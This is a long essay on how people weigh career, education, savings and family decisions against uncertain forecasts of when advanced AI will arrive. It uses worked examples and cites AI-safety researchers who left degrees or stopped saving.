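Starting work beats the PhD only if a year's work in the two-year case is worth more than about 3.4 times a year's work in the other two. Multiplier assumes that early work has three times the leverage, which is just short of that threshold. But the threshold depends heavily on a guess about how much the PhD adds. It drops to 2.2 with a training multiplier of 2.3 and rises to 6.5 with a multiplier of 3. The comparison depends just as much on the forecast. The plans tie if she moves 11 percentage points of credence from the 16-year case to the two-year case, and the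 early-leaning credences shift much more than that.

The largest loss in the table, 11.5 units, applies only if she starts work and never goes back to university. If she instead begins the PhD after two years, and AI takes 16 years to arrive, she ends with 24.5 units and recovers 8.5 of the 11.5. If she waits until year six, she recovers only 2.5. Going back is also risky, because she won't know how much time is left. If she returns in year two and AI arrives in year six, she achieves 2 units, when staying at work would have given her 6.

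A PhD student who guessed wrong can recover less. If AI arrives in two years, she can recover nothing. If it arrives in six years and she leaves the PhD after two, she achieves 4 units, compared with 2.5 for finishing the degree and 6 for never starting it.

These units leave out money, health, family and the effects on other people in the field.

| Mistake | Loss | Can anyone recover it? |
|---|---|---|
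| Planned for early arrival, AI comes late | Unfinished degree | Often, if the university will take the student back |
| | Retirement savings | Yes, but it costs more every year |
| | Postponed children | Only for a limited number of years |
| | Too few senior people in the field | Yes, but only as fast as people can train |
| | Credibility with governments and the public | Slowly, if at all |
| Trained for late arrival, AI comes early | Work not done before AI arrived | No |
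| | Salary given up while studying | Probably not in time |
| | Too few people available when decisions matter most | Partly, if students leave to help |
| Either | Health | Often, but not always |

### Students who left university

In 2025 Forbes reported on students who were leaving Harvard and MIT because of AI. Some feared AI itself, others feared it would automate their jobs before they could start them, and some wanted to join the AI boom while it lasted, according to *Strah od 'superinteligentne' AI tjera studente Harvarda i MIT-a da napuste faks*, an article in the Croatian outlet 24sata.

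Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, feared that AGI would kill her before she could graduate. She left to become a technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. In March 2026 she was still writing a newsletter on machine learning safety. A four-year degree that began in 2023 would end in mid-2027, so nobody can yet say whether she would have had time to finish.

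Joshua Clymer would have had time to finish his degree, even by his own forecast. He took a gap year from Columbia in autumn 2022, and by the following May he saw no reason to spend two more years on a diploma, according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He had told a former classmate not to expect a job in computer science, and he thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades. If he had gone back that autumn, he would have graduated in about 2025, only a tenth of the way through that period. His better reason for leaving was that he could do useful work immediately.

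He seems to have lost little by it. According to METR's *Josh Clymer*, he was a project manager at the Center for AI Safety and then studied catastrophic risks at METR. He later became a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to MATS's *Joshua Clymer*, testimony at a Senate hearing cited his work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe.

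These stories can't show how leaving usually turns out. Blair, Clymer and a former Stanford student who shared Clymer's office all worked for the same organisation, where reporters could easily find them. A student who left, failed to get a job and went back a year later would be unlikely to make the news.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who wrote the November list of urgent work, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, every year at college is a year taken from it. For a student with two years of study left and five years until automation, leaving now means five working years instead of three. Finishing the degree would have to make her about 1.7 times as productive to make up for the lost years. If automation is 16 years away, it would have to make her only 1.14 times as productive. His argument also depends on someone hiring her now, which is often the harder part.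 According to one reply to *Dropping out isn't a plan*, a programmer who quits to study AI safety can get another programming job, but many students aren't yet useful enough for anyone to hire. According to another, leaving without a plan can be defensible because university may take up the attention a student needs to make one.

Few students face a strict choice between full-time study and none. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student who has finished one year at Georgia Tech estimates that their effort fell from about 65% of the maximum in the first semester to 40% in the second, and expects about 15% in the next. One reply suggested switching to an easier subject that would take perhaps 15 hours a week, and called a degree a good insurance policy in case AI takes longer. If the easier subject leaves 70% of the student's working time for AI safety, three more years of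 study need to raise later output by only 16% to break even under the base credences, or 33% under the early-leaning ones. The student admits that their belief in short timelines is "pretty unprincipled" and worries about not yet understanding the problem well enough to contribute.

Leaving university without a degree costs more in lost earnings the longer AI takes to arrive. If not having a degree lowered someone's pay by $20,000 a year, they would lose $40,000 over two years and $320,000 over 16. The loss might be much smaller for a student like Blair, who would be leaving for a job at a research organisation. Many people leave university because they have run out of money or failed their courses, so the average pay of people who leave is a poor guide to what she would earn. Not having a degree would matter more if she later wanted to work in government.

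A PhD student also gives up income. If she receives a stipend of $40,000 a year instead of a salary of, say, $100,000, she gives up $300,000 over five years, or $120,000 if AI arrives after two.

A student on approved leave can usually return to the same course. After several years away, rent and family are likely to be bigger obstacles than the university's rules. The calculation with a PhD in year two or year six suggests that someone who means to return should do so early. No one knows how many of the students who left over AI will go back.

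### Savings and family plans

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade, according to Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*, and he thinks there is an over 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. Others who worry about AI give much lower figures. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10%. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* points out that Soares's choice shows how strongly he believes his forecast but is not evidence that the forecast is correct.

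Suppose a saver skips putting away $10,000 a year for ten years and then has 25 years left before retirement. If investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, she will retire with about $426,000 less. She can still make up the gap by saving an extra $8,900 a year for those 25 years. If she skips another ten years first, she will need to save about an extra $31,900 a year for the remaining 15, which few people could afford.

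Saving can be worthwhile even when the risk of extinction is high. At the same growth rate, a dollar becomes $3.39 in 25 years, so saving it beats spending it on average unless the chance that she never needs the money is above about 70%. This calculation treats a dollar as equally useful at any age, but someone who reaches old age with no savings will need it badly. Soares's published figure covers only ten years, so it doesn't show whether he would put the chance of never needing the money above 70%.

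Savings could also stop mattering without anyone dying. *Rational retirement plans* considers a utopia and a dystopia in which money makes no difference, but its author saves anyway, mainly for a sense of normality. In a discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one person doubts that people in their twenties and thirties should save for retirement in a world like that of 2026. Another replies that an intelligence explosion might enormously increase the value of ordinary investments. If so, short timelines would be a reason to save more. So people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how much to save.

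Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a choice that is easier to undo. In 2023 he told Marketplace that he wasn't putting money into his retirement account because he wanted access to the money in a disaster. If he kept it elsewhere, he lost mainly the tax advantages. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* reports that by 2025 he also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired.

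The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon were not saving for their children's college education, because they expected AI to be smarter than most people by then. Sharon had also decided against returning to an office job. The children were 8 and 6 in May 2023, so the elder would normally start college in about 2033. Ord's forecast implies less than a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by that year. If the Korineks are wrong, they could pay from their income, or the children could borrow and so bear part of the cost of a forecast they didn't make.

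Decisions about having children are harder to reverse, and either forecast can delay them. Someone who expects catastrophe within a few years may not want to start a family. Someone who expects longer timelines and starts a PhD may wait until they earn a proper salary, and the median computer science PhD graduate is already 30.

### Regret about waiting, and about hurrying

Todd almost regrets not moving to AI in 2015 or 2016. As AI timelines shortened, he came to see building the effective altruism community as one step too indirect, and in the last few years he has worked on AI himself. The people who moved in 2015 did well partly because AI did not arrive in 2018 and they had a decade to become senior. His experience therefore supports starting early, but it doesn't support planning as if only the next year matters.

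*My personal apology to Eliezer Yudkowsky for not working on ASI risk* (2025) expresses a stronger regret. Its author spent a few months in 2022 studying the risks of artificial superintelligence, chose not to work on them, and was working on them full-time by 2025. They had underestimated how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to get countries to cooperate, and they thought the three-year delay might become the biggest regret of their life. Another person left an AI PhD in 2016 because they thought deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was a fad. The length of the training had nothing to do with that mistake, and finishing the PhD would have left them unusually well prepared for what followed.

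After *The Precipice* came out in 2020, Ord thought the critical moment was too close for another book to be worth writing. In his Forethought essay, he says he overestimated the strength of that argument, though time may still turn out to be short. By 2025, transformative AI had not arrived, and a book begun in 2020 would have had about five years to take effect. His regret is more informative than most because he criticises his reasoning rather than relying on how events turned out.

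Few people predict AGI with a date precise enough to be proven wrong. In 2015, one researcher expected it in about 2025, and he has since moved his median to around 2030. An error like that does little harm to someone who would have worked on AI anyway, but it does much more to someone who gave up a degree or stopped saving because they expected AGI by that date.

Changing plans too often also wastes time. Expectations of early AGI rose after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, fell during 2025, and rose sharply again in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. AI became steadily more useful throughout. A student who spent three months changing plans at each swing would have lost nine months in about a year and a half.

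### What the field loses

Newcomers to AI safety read the same few forecasts and often listen to the same podcasts, so many of them are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Their mistakes would partly cancel out if they made them independently.

If most people entering AI safety skip long training and advanced AI takes 16 years to arrive, the field will be short of research leads and senior officials in the 2030s. With fewer supervisors, organisations could also hire fewer newcomers. Quick studies of today's models could be of little use by 2035. Ord notes that transformers, the design behind current language models, did not exist nine years before his essay. Meanwhile, the slower foundational work that might have lasted would not have been done.

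If most of them train and AI arrives in two years, every 100 students like the undergraduate leave 200 years of work undone. That is far less than the 1,150 units the same 100 people would lose by starting work instead of training if AI took 16 years. However, the work lost if AI came early would include testing models and drafting laws just when governments and companies most needed it. Students could leave their courses to help, but many would need months to become useful.

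The field could also lose credibility by naming dates. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. He thinks most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining, rather than as a median, as academics may hope. The risk has grown since he wrote, because the AI Futures Project now actually expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If governments slowed AI down, partly because of such warnings, the public might still conclude that the forecasters had raised a false alarm.

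People who said there was plenty of time could be just as wrong as those who warned too early, but if advanced AI arrives soon, there may be little opportunity to criticize them for it. Forecasters therefore risk their reputations mostly by warning too early, so those who care about their standing have a reason to name later dates than they believe.

### Distress and overwork

People suffer from fear of AI before anyone knows whose forecast was right. Clymer told Marketplace in 2023 that he felt as if a doctor had given him a diagnosis, and that he wanted to go home and hug his parents. The discussion in *Requiem for a transhuman timeline* includes someone who went into medicine because they saw it as "applied transhumanism", a way to overcome human limits with technology. Contributors disagreed about whether to grieve for that future. One thought it unwise to mourn something not yet lost,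 and another replied that it was also unwise to pretend everything would be fine. Soares sounds calmer than either. He told his interviewer that people have always lived with the threat of plague and war, and that you do what you can and then live a good life.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. People who are struggling may be more likely to write about it, or they may leave the field and write nothing, so these accounts could overstate or understate the problem. They also don't separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the work. A PhD can harm mental health, as Gleave and Wehner both warn, and so can a long job search with no replies.

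People in the field also disagree about how hard to work. One cited burnout as a big reason to ease off and argued that most people should save their hardest effort for when the end is visibly near, unless they already think it is less than two years away. Another, who works 50 to 70 hours a week, said he would work about as hard if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer.

Suppose someone works longer hours for two years and produces 25% more, gaining half a year of work, but then burns out and loses a full year. If AI arrives at the end of the two years, she keeps the gain. If it takes 6 or 16 years, she ends up half a year behind. Under the base credences, she is more than twice as likely to end up behind as ahead. Under the early-leaning credences, she comes out slightly ahead on average, but only if the extra hours produce extra work and she recovers completely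 within the year.

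## How people hedge

People can limit some of these losses in advance by hedging, which means accepting a somewhat worse result in one case to avoid a much worse one in another. Hedging makes most sense when each further loss hurts more than the last, as when someone is running out of money for rent. It makes less sense for a person's effect on AI risk. If the aim is to do as much good as possible on average, a plan that achieves nothing if AI comes early can still be the right one.

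In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview, Ord thinks people often mistakenly choose the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact. Someone whose five-year project becomes obsolete overnight may feel like a "chump", but that doesn't show the decision to start it was bad. So a hedge that lowers a person's average impact needs some other justification, such as protecting their health or income.

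### Useful work during training

A PhD student can hedge against AI arriving early by choosing research that could matter before she graduates. With a training multiplier of 2.5 and the base credences, working at 0.3 of the normal rate during a five-year PhD raises her average output from 9.25 units to 10.5. If AI arrives in two years, she will have produced at least 0.6 units.

This hedge fails if the urgent topic teaches her much less, but the useful work can make up for some lost training. It offsets a drop in the multiplier from 2.5 to about 2.2 under the base credences, or to about 1.8 under the early-leaning credences. Kidd points out in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* that some research agendas aimed at early arrival are better preparation for long-term research than others, so she may not have to lose much training.

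Slow research might also become useful early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* discusses starting long-term projects now so that AI agents can take them over within a couple of years. A commenter there notes that this goal calls for somewhat different priorities than ordinary long-term research. A student who expected agents to finish her project would presumably write up her open questions and partial results early, even if they were untidy. But she would need someone with enough computing power to pick the project up, and agents that people can trust to do safety research.

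### A staged plan

A staged plan puts off the long investment until a set review. In the crudest version, the undergraduate works for two years and then does a five-year PhD whatever happens. Suppose she produces nothing useful while studying (r = 0). She gets 2 units if AI arrives in two or six years. If it takes 16, she gets 2 units plus nine years of work at the higher rate. Her average is

0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × (2 + 9m) = 2 + 2.7m

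Working throughout averages 7.8 and starting the PhD now averages 3.7m. The staged plan beats working throughout only if m is above about 2.15, and it beats an immediate PhD only if m is below 2. No multiplier meets both conditions, so delay alone never gives her the best average. It does insure her against AI arriving in two years, because she will have done two years' work by then. With a multiplier of 2.5, the staged plan averages half a unit less than starting the PhD now.

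The plan becomes much better if she learns before the review how much the PhD would help her. Suppose the PhD is equally likely to give her a multiplier of 4 or of 1, and after two years she will know which. She can work first and then start the PhD only if the multiplier is 4, or start the PhD first and quit after two years if it is 1.

| AI arrives in | Work throughout | PhD now, never quit | Work two years, then decide | PhD now, quit if the fit is poor |
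|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 years | 6 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 years | 16 | 27.5 | 27 | 29 |
| Average | 7.8 | 9.25 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Working first averages 12.8 units in the good case and 7.8 in the bad one, while starting the PhD averages 14.8 and 5.8. Both options average 10.3 across the two cases, one unit more than starting a PhD and never quitting. But only a student who works first achieves anything if AI arrives in two years.

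The tie depends on assuming that every year of work counts equally, she doesn't improve on the job, she can quit without penalty, and a university will still admit her in two years. The most important assumption is that she would learn as much about the PhD from two years in a job as from two years in the PhD.

Working first comes out ahead by 5.1 to 4.1 under the early-leaning credences, and by 5.2 to 4.4 under the base credences if the value of a year's work falls by 10% annually. Starting the PhD comes out ahead by 11.2 to 10.8 if she does useful work at 0.3 of the normal rate while studying, and by 10.8 to 10.3 if one year as a student is enough to tell her whether to quit. That last case is plausible because she can learn from a job whether she likes research, but not what it is like to work for a particular professor.

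A review is useful only if she decides beforehand what would change her mind. In the example, if AI hasn't arrived after two years, it must arrive either four or fourteen years after that. If her multiplier is 4, she should start the PhD unless she is more than about 85% confident in the earlier date. If it is 2.5, the limit is about 68%. She could write down both figures now, along with the evidence she would accept about her own fit, such as the opinion of two researchers who have supervised her.

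She will probably get clearer evidence about her fit than about dates, since Ord doubts that the uncertainty about dates will be resolved before the events happen. She also has less time than the example suggests. If she starts work in autumn 2027 and wants the option of starting a PhD in autumn 2029, she has to apply by about December 2028, after only 15 months of work. Chughtai advises applying regardless of what she thinks at that point, which would give her a few more months to decide.

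Staged plans fail when people skip the review or explain away the result. Wehner kept to his plan and left his PhD, but someone with a comfortable job and a mortgage may find it harder to go back to a student stipend, even when the triggers they set have been met.

### Leave instead of resignation

The undergraduate's average of 10.3 for working first depends on her getting a PhD place later. With only an even chance of a place, the average would fall to about 9, slightly worse than starting the PhD now and never quitting. Deferring entry, if the university allows it, removes most of that risk, as does approved leave for a student who has already started.

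Trevor Levin, who worked out the master's degree example, has taken four years' leave from a master's programme and says he probably won't go back. The leave may still have been worth having as insurance. His case also suggests that a reserved place becomes less valuable over time, as the holder's work experience begins to count for more than the degree.

A place is also worth less if the funding or the supervisor has gone. American universities have been cutting PhD places and losing grants, so a student should ask whether her funding will be held for as long as her place. She should also ask how long she may stay away, whether she may work full-time meanwhile and, if she is a foreign student, how leave would affect her visa. She should get the answers in writing, since a professor who made an informal promise may have left by the time she returns.

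Employees can ask for something similar. The civil servant could look for a secondment, in which her department lends her to another organisation and keeps a post open for her. She would have a year or two at the think tank without giving up her grade. But her superiors may promote colleagues who stayed, and a reorganisation could abolish her post while she is away.

### Savings and a fallback job

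Savings protect against a long job search and against AI taking longer than expected. Suppose the mid-career engineer resigns to apply for fellowships, with a round every four months and a one-in-four chance in each. He has a 42% chance of still having no place after three rounds, when a year's savings would run out, and an 18% chance after six rounds, or two years. He would do much better to apply while he still has a salary.

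However, someone who spends an extra year in an unrelated job to save money gives up a year of direct work, which is 13% of the average working time under the base credences and 22% under the early-leaning ones. That may be worthwhile for someone with no family money to fall back on, but few people need to spend a second year this way.

Todd recommends planning for failure. In his "ABZ" framework, which he discussed again on SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), people name a preferred plan (A), some nearby alternatives (B) and a fallback they could live with if everything else went wrong (Z).

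AI itself can ruin the fallback. An engineer who leaves programming for AI safety may assume that he can always return, but programming is among the first jobs AI agents are learning to do. His fallback could lose its value just when a surge in AI progress also makes his savings plan look too relaxed, so Plan Z needs a review date as well. Todd recommends continually moving to whatever work AI can't yet do, and he told Qureshi (2026) that he doesn't expect any skill to be a permanent solution.

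An engineer who keeps his job can still hedge against AI arriving early by giving money to people doing urgent work. But donations can't quickly produce experienced researchers. Todd said that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter.

### A plan that pays off at every date

Kidd suggests that people who dislike risk blend their plans for different dates. How they do this matters a good deal. Suppose the undergraduate splits her week evenly between direct work and a PhD, which takes ten years part-time. With a multiplier of 2.5, she gets 1 unit if AI arrives in two years, 3 if it takes six and 20 if it takes sixteen. Her average is 7.5, lower than if she did direct work throughout (7.8) or did the PhD full-time (9.25).

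The split works badly because most of a degree's benefit comes after it ends, and she has doubled the time it takes. Doing safety research during a full-time PhD works much better because the same hours count as both training and direct work. That kind of overlap is worth looking for in a mixed plan.

A mixed plan may also be easier to stick to. One of Kidd's readers imagined someone who thinks AI is seven times as likely to arrive early as late, but who expects to achieve eight times as much if it arrives late. By the exercise's logic, they should work as if AI will arrive late, even though they think it probably won't. The reader thought this cognitive dissonance could be counterproductive. Such a person might achieve more in practice with a plan that includes some urgent work, even if its expected impact is slightly lower on paper.

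In policy, the overlap can come from where a person works. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent …* recommends preparing broadly, staying close to where openings are likely to appear, and remaining flexible enough to act fast when they do. The civil servant could do this by transferring to an office that handles AI, where she would still be eligible for promotion. But the opening she is waiting for may never come, and if a different one does, her knowledge may be too broad for anyone to need her.

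### Can long investments wait?

Some people argue for doing urgent work first, because it has to happen now if AI comes soon, while long investments can wait if AI comes late. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree in their note for Forethought. They say that direct work aimed at early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. But they add that postponing everything useful for late arrival would have drawbacks.

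People can easily underestimate the loss from such a delay. If the undergraduate postpones her PhD by two years and AI arrives in 16 years, she gains two years of untrained work now and loses two years of trained work at the end. With a multiplier of 2.5, she gains 2 units and loses 5. The civil servant loses more. In the earlier example, spending two years at the think tank first would gain her 4 units, but she would lose two years at the top of the civil service, worth 20 units in total. Her average under the base credences would fall from 36 to 30. The loss would be smaller if her think tank experience let her re-enter the civil service at a higher grade.

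Anything that grows by a percentage each year has the same problem. If a research field or a movement grows by 10–25% a year, starting it two years late leaves it 17–36% smaller at every later date than it would have been. Extra money at the end may not make up the difference, because people need time to train their successors.

Ord made this case in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), for the Global Priorities Project, but recommended almost the opposite order. He wrote that people should spend the following decade mostly improving their skills, gaining influence and building a movement, and leave most research on specific risks for later. One reason was that people are "nearsighted" about distant problems. Someone who worked on AI safety for ten years might find that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved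 it anyway. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

He also mentioned "serial depth", meaning that some work has stages that people can't do at the same time, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. This is the best reason to think some investments need consecutive years, but he was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

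Ord had expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building a movement to specialist technical work, and this order followed from the forecasts of the time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away. By his earlier reasoning, the best advice should have shifted a long way towards specialist technical work by now.

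One reply to the 2014 essay gave another reason not to leave things for later: a movement might break up, or a person might lose interest. This applies whether someone puts off safety research or a PhD. A student who plans to do safety research after her PhD may drift into another field, and a safety researcher who plans to do a PhD later may never apply.

The choice depends largely on how much urgent work is worth in the two-year case. With a multiplier of 2.5, working for two years and then doing the PhD beats starting the PhD now if a year's work in that case is worth more than about 1.8 times a year's work in the other two. Multiplier's threefold leverage would be enough. Under that assumption, delay alone can be the best plan, which it never is when all years count equally. The argument for doing urgent work first is therefore reasonable for the undergraduate, whose PhD can wait, and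 weaker for the civil servant, whose most valuable years come after a long rise to seniority.

### Hedging across people

Two people can hedge better by specializing than by each splitting their time. If two identical students both split their weeks between work and a part-time PhD, together they produce 2, 6 or 40 units, depending on whether AI arrives in two, six or sixteen years. If one works full-time and the other does a full-time PhD, they produce 2, 8.5 or 43.5. Two people gain more if each takes the role that suits them, which usually means that established people focus on early arrival and students prepare for later dates.

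According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, Ord thinks governments and the AI safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each period when advanced AI might plausibly arrive. Individuals needn't prepare for all of them. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to build up real influence over a decade, shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to that risk and still be the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative.

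Specialisation only works as a hedge if people make different choices, and people who use the same figures make the same one. Suppose 100 students share the undergraduate's base credences. If they all think a PhD has a multiplier of 2.2, they will all do one, and none of them will be working if AI arrives in two years. If they all think the multiplier is 2.0, none of them will do a PhD, even though nobody can measure the difference between 2.0 and 2.2.

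Each student's calculation wrongly treats the hundredth person's work as equal to the first's. If instead every doubling of the number of people preparing for a period adds the same amount of progress, the field does best when each period's share of people matches its share of importance. By Greenblatt's estimates, 15% of the field should then prepare for decisions before 2029, or 44% with Levin's adjustment for leverage. The 44% partly counts neglectedness twice, because Levin's adjustment already allows for how few people work on early arrival, so the best share on these estimates is probably between the two. Using the forecasts of November 2026 would raise that share. Even at 44%, more than half the field would be preparing for later dates.

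Nobody coordinates the overall mix of work. Ord asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to think about it, and a few organisations have enough influence to change it. 80,000 Hours reaches many people choosing a career, and Coefficient Giving funds many of the jobs. But a newcomer can't ask anyone how many others have just made the same choice. Kidd sensibly advises people to consider what would happen if everyone followed his exercise, but this requires each person to guess what the rest are doing.

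### Hedging or betting?

A community hedges against AI arriving early by putting somewhat more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord suspects, but isn't sure, that people already working on AI risk have gone further and are betting on early arrival. In the Forethought essay, he bases this on seeing many more appeals for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival.

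Published appeals are a poor guide to what people do, because someone doing a PhD has little reason to publish an appeal for more PhDs. 80,000 Hours published its appeal in November, after Ord wrote, so the appeals have probably become more one-sided since then.

One person who replied to Ord's essay argued that the community isn't hedging well at all against early arrival. They thought there was too much research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which is less likely to succeed in a short time, and too little effort to delay advanced AI. They had also seen almost no reports on other AI problems that discussed how to solve them if AI came soon. Levin isn't sure that the field's actual split is far from his adjusted shares.

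These three views conflict less than they seem to, because many people could be working with early arrival in mind, as Ord suspects, on projects that wouldn't help much if it happened. But all three are impressions, and no published survey appears to show how the field divides its effort among possible arrival dates. Delaney suggested that someone should find out, and one of his readers proposed a grid with types of work as rows, periods as columns, and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Comparing the ratings with the number of people in each cell would show where too few people are working. Work that rated highly in every column would suit anyone who is very unsure about dates.

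The counting would be awkward because a single project can help at several dates and people may give whichever answer sounds most urgent. But it need not take much work. MATS could ask its applicants, and 80,000 Hours could ask users of its AI advisor, when they expect their work to start helping and what they would do if AI took ten years longer. Both could then publish the totals.
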